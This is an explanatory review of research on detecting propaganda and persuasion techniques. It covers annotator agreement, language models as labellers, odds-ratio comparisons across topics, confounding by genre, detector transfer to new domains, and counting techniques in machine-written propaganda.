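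Rare techniques have too few examples, in addition to the problems with their definitions. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) reports that the English part of this dataset has examples of only 19 of the 23 techniques, so a detector trained on English alone cannot learn the other four. One remedy is to drop rare techniques. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) leaves out every technique that makes up less than 2% of the training labels, which reduces the list to 16. Loaded language, name-calling and doubt make up 51% of those labels. Dropping the rare techniques makes the score more reliable, but it then covers fewer kinds of persuasion.

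Progress since 2020 is hard to track because each team measures overlap between spans differently. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) compared old and new systems on the 2020 corpus with a single measure. The system that won the span-finding task averaged an F1 of 0.09 across techniques, and the third-placed system averaged 0.17. A Mistral language model with 24 billion parameters reached 0.24 after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the labelled articles. The same model did about as well without fine-tuning when a program optimised its instructions.

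Afroz and colleagues also labelled Indian news articles with 20 techniques. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.41 on these articles, well below the 0.63 that pairs of human annotators reached on a similar overlap measure. The human figure comes from only 20 articles with 46 spans, and it may understate how well people agree on ordinary articles because the researchers deliberately included ambiguous cases.

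### Language models as annotators

Developers could do without a separate detector by giving a general-purpose language model the definitions and asking it to mark the techniques. The headline results of early tests on the news corpus conflict. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina, 2023) found that GPT-4 came close to a fine-tuned model, with an F1 of 0.58 compared with 0.63, and beat it on seven of 14 techniques. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) reported a macro-average F1 of 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 0.67 for a fine-tuned baseline.

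Much of the difference comes from the task. Sprenkamp and colleagues asked which techniques occurred anywhere in an article. A typical article in the corpus contains several instances of loaded language, so a model can often be correct by listing that technique for every article. When they asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, its precision rose, but it scored zero on five techniques.

Jose and Greenstadt asked the language models to find the passages themselves. The baseline system that scored 0.67 had won the 2020 naming task, and its score appears to come from that task, in which programs were given the correct passages. The other baseline, the 2019 detector, had to find the passages itself and scored 0.14. The language models therefore did about as well as the 2019 detector at the same job, and the gap of 0.51 between them and the 2020 system probably exaggerates how far they trailed.

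Some of the models' apparent errors may also have been correct labels. The models marked many passages that the annotators had not, and Jose and Greenstadt asked whether the annotators had missed real instances. This is plausible given how often one annotator missed what another found. To find out, researchers could mix the models' extra marks with the original labels and have experts judge them without knowing which were which.

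In *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques* (2026), Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues tested labelling in Lithuanian, a language with little labelled data. Four experts labelled 1,000 reader comments, mostly from news sites, for 14 techniques. Their agreement before discussion was 0.59 on a version of alpha for spans. The researchers then developed instructions for GPT-4.1 in four steps.

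Without a list of techniques, the model invented labels such as "Sowing Doubt and Distrust" and "Raising Doubts about Law-Enforcement Decisions". Giving it a list cut the number of different labels by 97%. The researchers then asked about one technique at a time and supplied its definition, which made the model find more instances but also produce many more false positives. The final prompt added conditions that a span had to meet and told the model to check its answer.

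With these final instructions, the average F1 across techniques was:

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 |

The newer GPT model did no better than GPT-4.1, but the comparison favours GPT-4.1 because the researchers had refined the instructions using that model. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were significantly worse. The study tested comments in a small language, so it doesn't show how these models would handle English news. Models released since then may do better.

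Butkienė and colleagues judged only the prompt for reductio ad Hitlerum good enough for practical use, with an F1 of 0.77. Reductio ad Hitlerum was among the hardest techniques to detect in the 2020 competition. It may be easier to spot in the comments because some writers use puns such as "Putler", which combines Putin and Hitler. The same technique can therefore be hard to detect in one collection and easier in another.

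GPT-4.1 also marked different passages when the same prompt was repeated. At the setting meant to minimise randomness, a single run missed 21% to 38% of the distinct passages marked over five runs. A developer who scored two models once each could mistake some of this variation for a difference between the models.

### Which errors average out

Variation of this kind matters less as the sample grows, if the errors are random. For example, if a detector marks about 10% of sentences and its errors are independent, the rate will typically vary by three percentage points between samples of 100 sentences, but by only 0.3 points between samples of 10,000. A detector that is unreliable on individual sentences can therefore give a stable rate for a model.

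A stable rate may still be wrong. For sentences, the rate that a detector reports on average is:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of technique-free sentences that the detector wrongly marks. If model A uses a technique in 10% of its sentences and model B in 30%, a detector with a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 will report 10.5% and 21.5%. It ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 11, and analyzing more text won't correct this.

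Even the ranking can be wrong if the detector makes different errors on different models' text. Suppose model B writes more subtly, so that recall on its text falls to 0.30 and the false-alarm rate to 0.02. The measured rate for model B will then be 10.4%, and the two models will look the same. Developers would need to check for such differences on machine-written text and on each new topic, and could then try to correct for them.

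F1 doesn't show whether a detector marks too much text or too little. A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has the same F1 (0.53) as one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, but the first marks half as much as the annotators did and the second twice as much. This ratio is recall divided by precision. In the Lithuanian study, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.82 on slogans, so it marked about seven times as much text as the experts. On flag-waving, it had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.26, so it marked about half as much. If the techniques were added into one total, a model's score would rise for anything that resembles a slogan and leave out much of its flag-waving.

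Human annotators have biases too. Annotators worked in pairs on the 2019 corpus, and their labels were then reviewed in meetings. Of the instances that one annotator had marked but their partner hadn't, 70% were kept for one annotator and 31% for another, which suggests that some people mark far more freely than others. If one such annotator labelled all of model A's text and the other labelled all of model B's, their habits would look like a difference between the models. Assigning texts to annotators at random turns this bias into noise that averages out, but it doesn't help with a bias that all the annotators share, such as a reluctance to see propaganda in views they agree with.

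On news like that in the corpora, the labels can be moderately reliable indicators of whether common techniques are present. A developer could reasonably use them to compare the use of loaded language or name-calling between large sets of articles. They are much weaker evidence about a single article, or about straw men even across many articles.

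## How much does technique use differ from topic to topic?

If technique use depends heavily on the topic, a developer who compares technique rates across domains is partly measuring differences between the topics. In *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (December 2024), Leite, Razuvayevskaya, Scarton and Bontcheva compared disinformation about Islamic issues, COVID-19, climate change and Russia's war on Ukraine to see how much technique use varies.

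The researchers ran a single detector on all the texts. It was trained on the labelled news articles from the SemEval-2023 competition and could give one sentence several labels. They kept only the 16 most common techniques. For each technique, they compared how often the detector marked it in one topic with how often it marked it in the other three.

### Reading an odds ratio

The study reports these comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p₁ is the share of sentences with a technique in one topic, and p₀ is the share in the other topics, then

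odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

For example, the detector marked loaded language in 11% of the climate sentences and in about 24% of the sentences on other topics:

odds ratio = (0.11 / 0.89) / (0.24 / 0.76) = 0.124 / 0.316 ≈ 0.39

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that loaded language was equally common in both groups of texts, so 0.39 means that it was much less common in the climate texts. It was 46% as common there (0.11 / 0.24), not 39%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when the technique is rare in both groups.

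An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a technique is. A ratio of 19 could describe a rise from 0.1% of sentences to 1.9%, or from 1% to 16%. The first rise would hardly affect a model's total score, but the second could make up most of it.

### The main contrasts

The detector found appeals to hypocrisy far more often in the war texts than elsewhere, with an odds ratio of 19.28. Appeals to authority had an odds ratio of 11.37 in the climate texts, and repetition had an odds ratio of 10.15 in the texts on Islamic issues. Doubt was common in all four topics.

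Some of these results are easy to explain. Climate change is a scientific question, so someone who wants to mislead people about it has a reason to cite scientists. Governments at war accuse each other of crimes and often reply that the accuser has done the same. Raising doubt is useful on any topic where the writer disputes an official account.

In a case study of climate disinformation, Leite and colleagues also examined the wording around each technique using LIWC, a program that counts how many of a text's words belong to categories such as emotion or religion. They found that the same technique was worded differently depending on the topic. For example, an appeal to fear might warn of ruinous energy bills in a climate text and of a nuclear strike in a war text.

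Part of this difference is unavoidable, because climate texts and war texts use different words whether or not they contain a technique. To show that the technique itself differs between topics, researchers would need to compare the marked sentences in each topic with unmarked sentences on the same topic. The difference in vocabulary still matters for a detector, which may have learned to recognise appeals to fear from words that seldom occur in climate texts.

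### Four topics, four kinds of text

The four collections differ in much more than topic. The climate texts are individual claims rather than articles, taken from the dataset that Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) describe in *CLIMATE-FEVER*. The team gathered more than 3,000 claims from the web, half from scientifically informed sources and half from climate sceptics. Climate scientists then helped select 1,535 that could be checked. Each had to be a single English sentence that was unambiguous and made sense by itself.

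Annotators compared each claim with five sentences from Wikipedia, and 253 claims received the label "refuted". The cross-domain study has almost the same number of climate sentences, 254, so they are probably the same texts. The label means that the evidence contradicts a claim, which doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

The selection rules alone could produce some of the contrasts. Requiring clear, checkable sentences excludes slogans and much angry commentary, so it is likely to reduce loaded language. It may also increase apparent appeals to authority, because a claim that has to make sense by itself often needs to name its source. Repetition of an earlier sentence can't appear in a collection of isolated sentences, even if it is common in climate sceptics' writing.

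For COVID-19, the study cites a dataset of social media posts and other short items, although its code repository names a different collection, CoAID. *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes the cited dataset. The fake items average about 22 words, and some came from fact-checking websites. One item, "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", reads like a fact-checker's summary of a hoax rather than the hoax itself, and it omits whatever techniques the original post used.

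The war texts are news articles, the genre the detector was trained on. They come from pro-Kremlin outlets covered in *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), a dataset that the same four researchers built from the work of experts who debunk such articles. Comparing war with the other topics therefore also means comparing pro-Kremlin outlets with other sources. The frequent charges of hypocrisy could be a habit of these outlets, whatever the topic. If so, they would also appear in the outlets' articles on vaccines, and might not appear in a Ukrainian newspaper's coverage of the same war.

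The war articles also appeared in many languages, whereas the climate claims and the COVID-19 posts are in English. Translation into English could change how often a detector finds a technique. Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* that translation may not preserve the language-specific features that signal some persuasion techniques.

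The texts on Islamic issues differ again. *Disinformation Detection About Islamic Issues on Social Media Using Deep Learning Techniques* covers material spread by social media pages and groups dedicated to attacking Islam. Like the war articles, these texts may reflect the style of one group of writers as much as the topic.

Because every topic came with its own genre, length and type of author, the study can't show whether a difference was caused by the topic or by one of these other factors. Statisticians call this confounding. A better study would compare the same kinds of text on every topic, such as full-length articles from the same ten outlets on climate, COVID-19 and the war. If appeals to hypocrisy were still many times more common in the war articles, the topic would be a much more likely cause.

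*CLIMATE-FEVER* would also allow a partial check, because it contains 655 claims that Wikipedia supported, collected in the same way as the refuted ones. If appeals to authority are just as common among the supported claims, they are typical of climate claims in general rather than specific to disinformation. This comparison would not separate topic from genre, but it would give developers a more relevant baseline, since most of what a model writes about climate is not disinformation.

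### Few cases and many comparisons

Loaded language appears in 11% of the 254 climate sentences, or about 28. Even if the 24% for the other topics were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.26 to 0.58. It is therefore fairly certain that loaded language is less common on climate than on the other topics, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The study also reports ratios as low as 0.01, which must rest on almost no cases. If a technique appears in 5% of sentences on the other topics, a ratio of 0.01 means that it appears in about one sentence in 1,900. A collection of 254 sentences is too small to show such a low rate, since a single instance would already give a ratio of 0.075. Ratios this extreme show little more than that the study found hardly any instances, and one more could make them several times larger.

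Sixteen techniques and four topics give 64 comparisons. If topics made no difference, about three of the 64 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest ratios but could plausibly explain small differences.

The usual uncertainty calculations also treat every sentence as an independent observation. Sentences from one article tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 sentences from 50 war articles contain less information than 1,000 sentences from separate articles. A few articles devoted to the West's double standards could account for many of the appeals to hypocrisy. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole articles instead of sentences.

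### Real use or detector error?

More data would not correct mistakes that the detector makes more often on some topics than on others. Suppose appeals to authority make up 3% of sentences in both climate texts and other texts, and the detector finds 60% of them in each. It wrongly marks 1% of the remaining sentences in the other texts, but 15% in the climate texts, where scientists and institutes come up constantly. In total, it will mark 2.8% of sentences in the other texts and 16.4% in the climate texts as appeals to authority, which gives an odds ratio of about 7 even though the true rates are identical.

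Such an error is plausible because, as Razuvayevskaya and colleagues explain, detecting techniques usually relies on an argument's structure and on verbal triggers, such as the mention of an authority. One claim that Diggelmann and colleagues found on the web begins "The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is misleading humanity". The claim attacks an authority, but a detector that reacts to the name of a famous scientific body might still label it an appeal to authority.

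A similar objection applies to the result for repetition. A sentence-level detector can't check what came earlier in a text, so it has to rely on repetition within the sentence or on phrases that often accompanied the label in training. Religious texts may contain many such set phrases. The ratio of 10.15 could reflect real repetition, religious vocabulary or both.

The detector's training data might also explain why doubt appears common on every topic. In the SemEval-2023 training data, doubt accounted for 15.6% of the labelled examples, second only to loaded language. A detector trained on such data may be biased towards labelling passages as doubt, whatever their topic.

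The cross-domain study cites a paper by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues for its detector. The best models in that paper had a micro-averaged F1 of about 0.44 on English news and 0.43 across nine languages. The macro-averaged F1 was about 0.24. These scores are for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. The cross-domain study names a related model, RoBERTa-Large, which may perform somewhat differently.

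The scores also varied widely between collections of news. With the same training, the best F1 for each language ranged from 0.59 for Italian to 0.27 for Greek, which was not in the training data. If errors differ this much between sets of news articles, they could also differ between articles about a war and isolated claims about the climate.

Checking the detector against human labels on each of the four topics would show how much of the contrast is detector error. The abstract doesn't mention such a check, and the instructions in the study's code repository go straight from running the detector to the analysis. Having annotators label even a few hundred sentences per topic would give a rough estimate of recall and false alarms for the common techniques. The odds ratios measure what the detector marks, so until someone does this, they are only indirect evidence of how the writers' use of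 techniques differs by topic.

### What human annotators found in Slavic texts

A corpus labelled by people avoids detector error. Piskorski and colleagues examined the link between topic and technique in their corpus of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. Two annotators labelled each of the 222 documents, and a curator checked and corrected their labels. The researchers also gave each document one or more topics, such as defence, migration or abortion.

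Loaded language was the most common technique, and attacks on reputation and manipulative wording were the most prominent categories on every topic. Several techniques were more specific:

- Appeals to values were more frequent in documents about abortion and demographics.
- Appeals to fear were especially important in debates on hate speech.
- Doubt and attacks on someone's reputation were frequent in documents about the EU, defence, migration and the war in Ukraine.

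The corpus therefore supports the claim that the mix of techniques changes with the topic. It doesn't show why, because topic again overlaps with language and genre. Of the 15 documents about abortion, 14 are Polish. All eight about hate speech are also Polish, and all seven about the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, are Bulgarian. Appeals to values and appeals to fear are both more common in the Polish debates than in the other two collections. Appeals to values may therefore be common in the abortion debates partly because they are common in the Polish parliament. Comparing the abortion debates with other Polish debates would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the parliament.

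The war is a better test because it is the most common topic in both the Bulgarian debates and the Russian posts. The table shows approximate rates calculated from the counts that Piskorski and colleagues published. The figures are shares of sentences, except in the first and last rows.

| | Bulgarian parliament | Polish parliament | Russian Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the war | 42 of 79 | 5 of 53 | 52 of 90 |
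| Any technique | 50% | 46% | 59% |
| Loaded language | 7.1% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Doubt | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 4.6% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Appeal to values | 1.3% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Causal oversimplification | 2.2% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Repetition | 2.7% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Marked spans per 1,000 words | 36 | 47 | 34 |

More than half of the documents in both the Bulgarian and the Russian collections are about the war, but the two collections use techniques at quite different rates. Doubt is more than twice as common among the Bulgarian speakers as in the Russian posts, and causal oversimplification is more than three times as common in the Russian posts.

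In the cross-domain study, appeals to hypocrisy were typical of war texts and had the highest of the main ratios. But here they are rare in the Russian posts, most of which are about the war, and about equally common in the two parliaments, even though the Polish one seldom discussed the war. The odds of finding one in a Bulgarian sentence are about six times those in a Russian sentence. One simple explanation is that members of parliament speak in front of opponents whose records they can attack, while people posting on Telegram may be writing for readers who already agree with them. Having an opponent to answer may therefore matter more than the topic of war.

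The two studies are compatible because they cover different sources, pro-Kremlin news outlets and Telegram channels. But the comparison suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the 19.28 figure applies to all text about war.

Repetition also seems to depend on genre. Politicians often repeat a phrase at the start of several sentences in a row to build up to a point, and a short post leaves less room for this. The odds ratio for repetition between the Polish debates and the Russian posts is about 10, nearly the same as the one Leite and colleagues reported for Islamic issues.

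The human labels also have weaknesses. A separate team annotated each language, so differences between languages may partly reflect how freely the teams marked text. The first and last measures of overall technique use in the table point to this. The Russian posts have the highest share of sentences with a technique but the fewest marked spans per 1,000 words, so a developer's choice between these measures would determine whether the posts rank first or last. Their 1,089 spans cover 1,218 sentences, so some spans must run across more than one sentence, while the Polish annotators marked 3,048 spans in 2,092 sentences. The Russian team may have marked whole passages where the Polish team would have marked several phrases, or the techniques may really take up more space in the Russian posts.

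The influence of topic would be easier to see if the genre stayed the same. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) describe the competition for which they first collected these documents. It also included debates from Croatia and Slovenia. In the competition's test data, the number of marked spans per 1,000 words was about 48 in the Polish debates, 37 in the Bulgarian, 22 in the Croatian and 14 in the Slovene. The Polish debates covered topics such as abortion and hate crime. Topics in the Slovene debates included the reorganisation of ministries, a guarantee fund for businesses and the operation of Maribor Airport.

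We would expect this if heated topics attract more techniques. However, the organisers also released a smaller set of Slovene debates for training, which had about 36 marked spans per 1,000 words, two and a half times the rate in the test debates. The Polish and Bulgarian rates hardly changed between the two sets. Either the Slovene parliament discussed much more heated topics in the training debates, or the annotators worked differently. In either case, a single batch of texts is a poor guide to how often a technique occurs in a parliament, let alone in a domain.

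### What a raw total would rank

Together, the two studies make it likely that technique rates differ between domains, probably by a large factor for some techniques. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the topic and how much from the genre, the author or the labelling. Any of these will affect the total number of techniques, so the cause hardly matters to someone who only wants to add them up.

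A model that imitated each of the three Slavic collections perfectly would use a technique in 59% of its sentences when writing Telegram posts and in 46% when writing speeches for the Polish parliament. A developer might conclude that the model was more persuasive on Telegram, when it had only matched the conventions of each setting.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between two models. Imagine that model B uses more techniques than model A in both domains, but the developer tests A mostly on war and B mostly on climate:

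| | Rate on climate | Rate on war | Share of test text about war | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 80% | 26% |
| Model B | 12% | 33% | 20% | 16% |

Model A's overall rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%, so it appears to use techniques far more often than model B. With equal amounts of text about each topic, the rates would be 20% for A and 22.5% for B. Such a reversal could easily happen in practice, because developers often choose their own test questions. It could also happen when one model writes longer answers about war and the developer pools all the sentences.

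Giving both models the same questions and averaging the rates by topic would remove this reversal. The average would still depend on how many topics of each kind the developer chose, and it would still mostly reflect common techniques such as loaded language.

Identical questions wouldn't allow a developer to compare domains either. A model with a rate of 30% on war and 10% on climate may be using the techniques more than people usually do when writing about war, or it may be matching the usual rate for each topic. To tell these apart, the developer would need to know how often people use the same techniques in the same kind of text on each topic. The existing collections don't provide this baseline for ordinary articles, let alone for conversations with chatbots, where the use of manipulative cues also varies by topic. Even with a baseline, a higher rate would be evidence of greater persuasive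 effect only if the techniques worked about equally well in both domains.

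## Can the techniques be detected on new topics and in machine-written text?

Most texts labelled for propaganda techniques are political news, so a developer who wants to score a model's text about health or finance will probably have to use a detector trained on political news. Few researchers have compared such a detector's labels for individual techniques with human labels on another subject. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* reports no such check, and Google DeepMind's researchers validated their automated judge of manipulative cues in only one domain. Each existing test has limitations, but together they give a fair idea of what carries over to new material.

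### Training on one domain, testing on another

In *Propainsight*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a detector on one domain helps it in another. They used 79 news articles with techniques labelled by humans and two sets written by GPT-4, with 497 articles about Russia's war on Ukraine and 593 about politics. For these two sets, GPT-3.5 reduced real news articles to neutral summaries, and GPT-4 rewrote the summaries to include randomly chosen techniques, which served as the labels.

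The researchers trained each detector on the target domain and then trained it further on another. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 of one of these detectors, the neural network that Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019. "Small" means they limited the training data to about the size of the news set.

| Tested on | Training data | Target domain only | After training on another domain |
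|---|---|---|---|
| War | Small | 0.139 | 0.281 (politics) |
| Politics | Small | 0.159 | 0.251 (war) |
| Politics | Full | 0.461 | 0.475 (war) |
| News | Small | 0.206 | 0.210 (politics) |
| News | Small for news, full for politics | 0.206 | 0.298 (politics) |

Data from another domain helped most when target-domain data was scarce. With the full war set, further training on politics made the detector worse at recognising techniques in war articles.

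These gains are weak evidence that detectors transfer. Every detector had already been given labelled examples from the target domain, so the test doesn't show how a news detector would perform on a subject without them. GPT-4 wrote both the war and politics articles by the same process, so a detector may have learned how GPT-4 inserts a technique, whatever the topic. Liu and colleagues also didn't check whether other sentences in these articles contained techniques, so a correct label could count as an error. Only the news articles had human labels, and the test set contained about 24 of them.

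Their results for GPT-4 Turbo are easier to interpret because they did not train it, so the amount of training data can't explain differences between topics. With one worked example in its prompt, it scored 0.145 on war, 0.269 on politics and 0.171 on news. It did almost twice as well on politics as on war, perhaps partly because the mix of techniques differed between the two sets. But a developer who used one prompted model for both subjects would still get labels of unequal quality.

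*Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on kinds of text they had never seen, although only for propaganda as a whole. A classifier trained on news articles had an F1 of 0.93 on other articles from the same collection, but only 0.62 on single sentences from different news articles and 0.51 on tweets. Both of these lower scores are worse than labelling everything propaganda, which would have had an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1) because half of each test set was propaganda.

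Classifiers trained on news sentences failed differently when the team gave them whole speeches. Their recall was 1.00 and their precision about 0.50, so they labeled practically every speech propaganda. A speech is far longer than a sentence, so it is more likely to contain something that resembles propaganda. The same could happen when a detector trained on sentences processes a long chatbot answer in one piece.

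The labels in this study were crude. Wang and colleagues treated speeches by Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as more propagandistic than those by Winston Churchill and Barack Obama. For tweets, they compared accounts run by a Russian influence operation in 2016 with random tweets from June 2009. A program could partly tell these two sets apart by the news events of each period. When they removed names of people and places, the F1 of one tweet classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.76 even when it was tested on the same domain it was trained on, so it had apparently learned some of the topic along with the propaganda.

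### Parliaments and social media

The 2025 competition on Slavic languages comes closer to the test a developer needs, because annotators labelled the test texts by technique. The organisers, Piskorski and colleagues, pointed the teams to labelled news articles and memes from earlier competitions and added a training set of only 77 documents of the kinds in the test, such as parliamentary debates. There was no Croatian training data. The table compares the best results with the F1 a program would get by marking every paragraph, calculated from the organisers' counts.

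| Test texts | Best F1 for finding any technique | F1 from marking every paragraph | Best macro-averaged F1 for naming techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Slovene | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Russian | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

In the four parliaments, programs were good at finding paragraphs that contained some technique. This held even for Croatian, although its 74 test paragraphs are too few for a precise score. For Russian, the best program had a similar score but hardly improved on marking every paragraph, because three quarters of them contained a technique.

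Naming the techniques was much harder everywhere. The organisers describe performance as "still below usable levels" even for the easier, more common techniques. They conclude from the Russian scores that the systems did not carry over well from parliamentary debates. In four of the five languages, the best system for naming techniques used OpenAI models with detailed instructions and no training examples. Training on old news labels therefore gave no clear advantage over giving a general-purpose model the definitions.

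A developer entering a new domain would probably do better to label some of its texts by hand. In *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had people label 30,000 tweets about the war in Ukraine as propaganda or not. They compared models trained on these labels with models trained on labels derived automatically from clues such as a tweet's source or replies calling it propaganda. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random propaganda tweet above a random non-propaganda tweet, so guessing would score 0.50.

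Models scored 0.64 when trained on automatic labels and 0.92 when trained on human labels. Maarouf and colleagues achieved more than half of that improvement, reaching 0.80, with only a small sample of human labels. Naming 25 techniques is harder than telling propaganda from other tweets and would need many more examples, especially of the rare techniques.

### Counting techniques in machine-written propaganda

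Machine-written text can differ from a detector's training data even on the same topic. Jose and colleagues tested this with their six sentence-level detectors, one per technique. The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.82 on the 2019 news corpus, compared with 0.30 for detecting exact phrases.

The 0.82 is probably not comparable with the lower scores other teams have reported on this corpus. For name-calling, the paper reports a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.84. An F1 for one class always lies between its precision and recall, so these figures must be averages over sentences with and without the technique. Sentences without it are usually easier to classify, so including them tends to raise the average.

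The researchers extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda and neutral articles based on those claims. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the results are more useful for judging the method than how current models write. Four other models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused to write the propaganda.

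Three experts then checked 200 of the articles without seeing the detectors' output. One expert read all 200 and the other two read 100 each. The table shows their agreement on how often each technique occurred in an article, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Technique | Agreement between experts | Agreement between detector and experts |
|---|---|---|
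| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name-calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The detector for loaded language agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. For appeal to fear, the experts agreed well with each other but the detector did not match them, so the problem is the detector rather than the definition. For doubt, which the researchers dropped, one expert's agreement with the detector was barely above chance.

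A detector's score on news was a poor guide to its agreement with the experts on machine-written articles. Flag-waving had the highest F1 on the news corpus, at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for loaded language, but its agreement with the experts was well below that of loaded language.

The check is also more lenient than it looks. It compares counts per article, so a detector that marked three wrong sentences would agree perfectly with an expert who marked three different ones. The sample mixed propaganda with neutral articles, so a detector could get much of its agreement just by giving the propaganda higher counts. Finally, the researchers treated all counts of four or more as equal, so the check can't show whether the detector distinguishes an article with five instances from one with 15.

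All 200 articles came from Llama 3.1. Nobody has tested whether the detectors make different errors on GPT-4o's writing, though the comparison between models depends on this. With that caveat, the table shows how the models' propaganda differed from propaganda articles written by people.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
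| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | No clear difference | About twice as much |
| Name-calling | Similar | About a third as much | About half as much |

The models seem to have relied more than the human writers on emotive and patriotic language and, except for GPT-4o, less on insults. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, which asked for one-sided, urgent articles, whereas the human writers were producing whatever their outlets usually publish. The study also counts techniques per article, so differences in length would affect the results. It is better evidence of what these models write when asked for propaganda than of how they persuade in ordinary use.

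### What fine-tuning changed

Jose and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 less willing to write propaganda. They paired neutral and propagandistic articles on the same claims and trained the model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate the neutral articles, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the neutral article in each pair, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both in one step. The researchers then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new claims, and a separate detector classified each whole article as propaganda or not.

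| Version of Llama 3.1 | Techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1 | 77% |
| SFT | 5.7 | 14% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

The fall from 24.1 to 1.8 is far too large for random detector errors to explain. Two experts read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing the detector's results. One judged 49 of them free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 free of it. A technique count can therefore show a large change in how a model writes.

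It is less clear whether the count can rank models with more similar styles. DPO left slightly fewer techniques per article than SFT, but the article-level detector classified twice as many DPO articles as propaganda. Either that detector responds to features that the five remaining techniques don't cover, or one of the detectors makes more errors on one version's text. The experiment also didn't measure whether the fine-tuned model's articles persuaded fewer readers.

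### When ordinary words trigger a label

Jose and colleagues read sentences that their detectors had marked and found several kinds of false alarm. The flag-waving detector reacted to phrases such as "our community" and "our state", and marked a message from someone praying for "our state" after an earthquake. The loaded-language detector marked a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing" at their lowest in years. The appeal-to-fear detector marked a factual sentence about people wondering, after an earthquake in Alaska, when a major quake would strike the west coast.

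Reported speech also caused errors. If a journalist writes that fans called a goalkeeper "useless", the detector may mark this as name-calling, although the journalist is only reporting the insult. The detector for doubt mostly marked questions.

One would expect these errors from detectors that rely on words. Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters from their corpus of Slavic debates and posts. It did poorly overall, but was somewhat useful for recognising loaded language, name-calling and flag-waving. It was much less useful for distraction and simplification, where an annotator has to follow the argument. To recognise whataboutism, for example, the annotator must remember the original issue to notice that someone has changed the subject.

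Words such as "deadly" or "collapse" are often used to influence the reader in political news, but in other domains they may be the normal terms. Health writers have to say that untreated sepsis can kill, and a public health agency might ask people to get vaccinated to protect "our community". Financial writers routinely describe prices as plunging or soaring, and "junk bonds" and "toxic assets" are established terms. A detector trained on political news could easily mark these as appeals to fear, flag-waving and loaded language.

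This would inflate scores in health and finance because the detector would raise more false alarms per sentence, and those false alarms would make up more of the total since real techniques are rarer there. The table shows what a detector would report in political news and in two cases of health advice if it found 80% of the sentences that contain a technique.

| | Political news | Health advice, same false-alarm rate | Health advice, higher false-alarm rate |
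|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that really contain a technique | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Other sentences wrongly marked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Reported technique rate | 23.8% | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| Share of marks that are correct | 84% | 25% | 14% |

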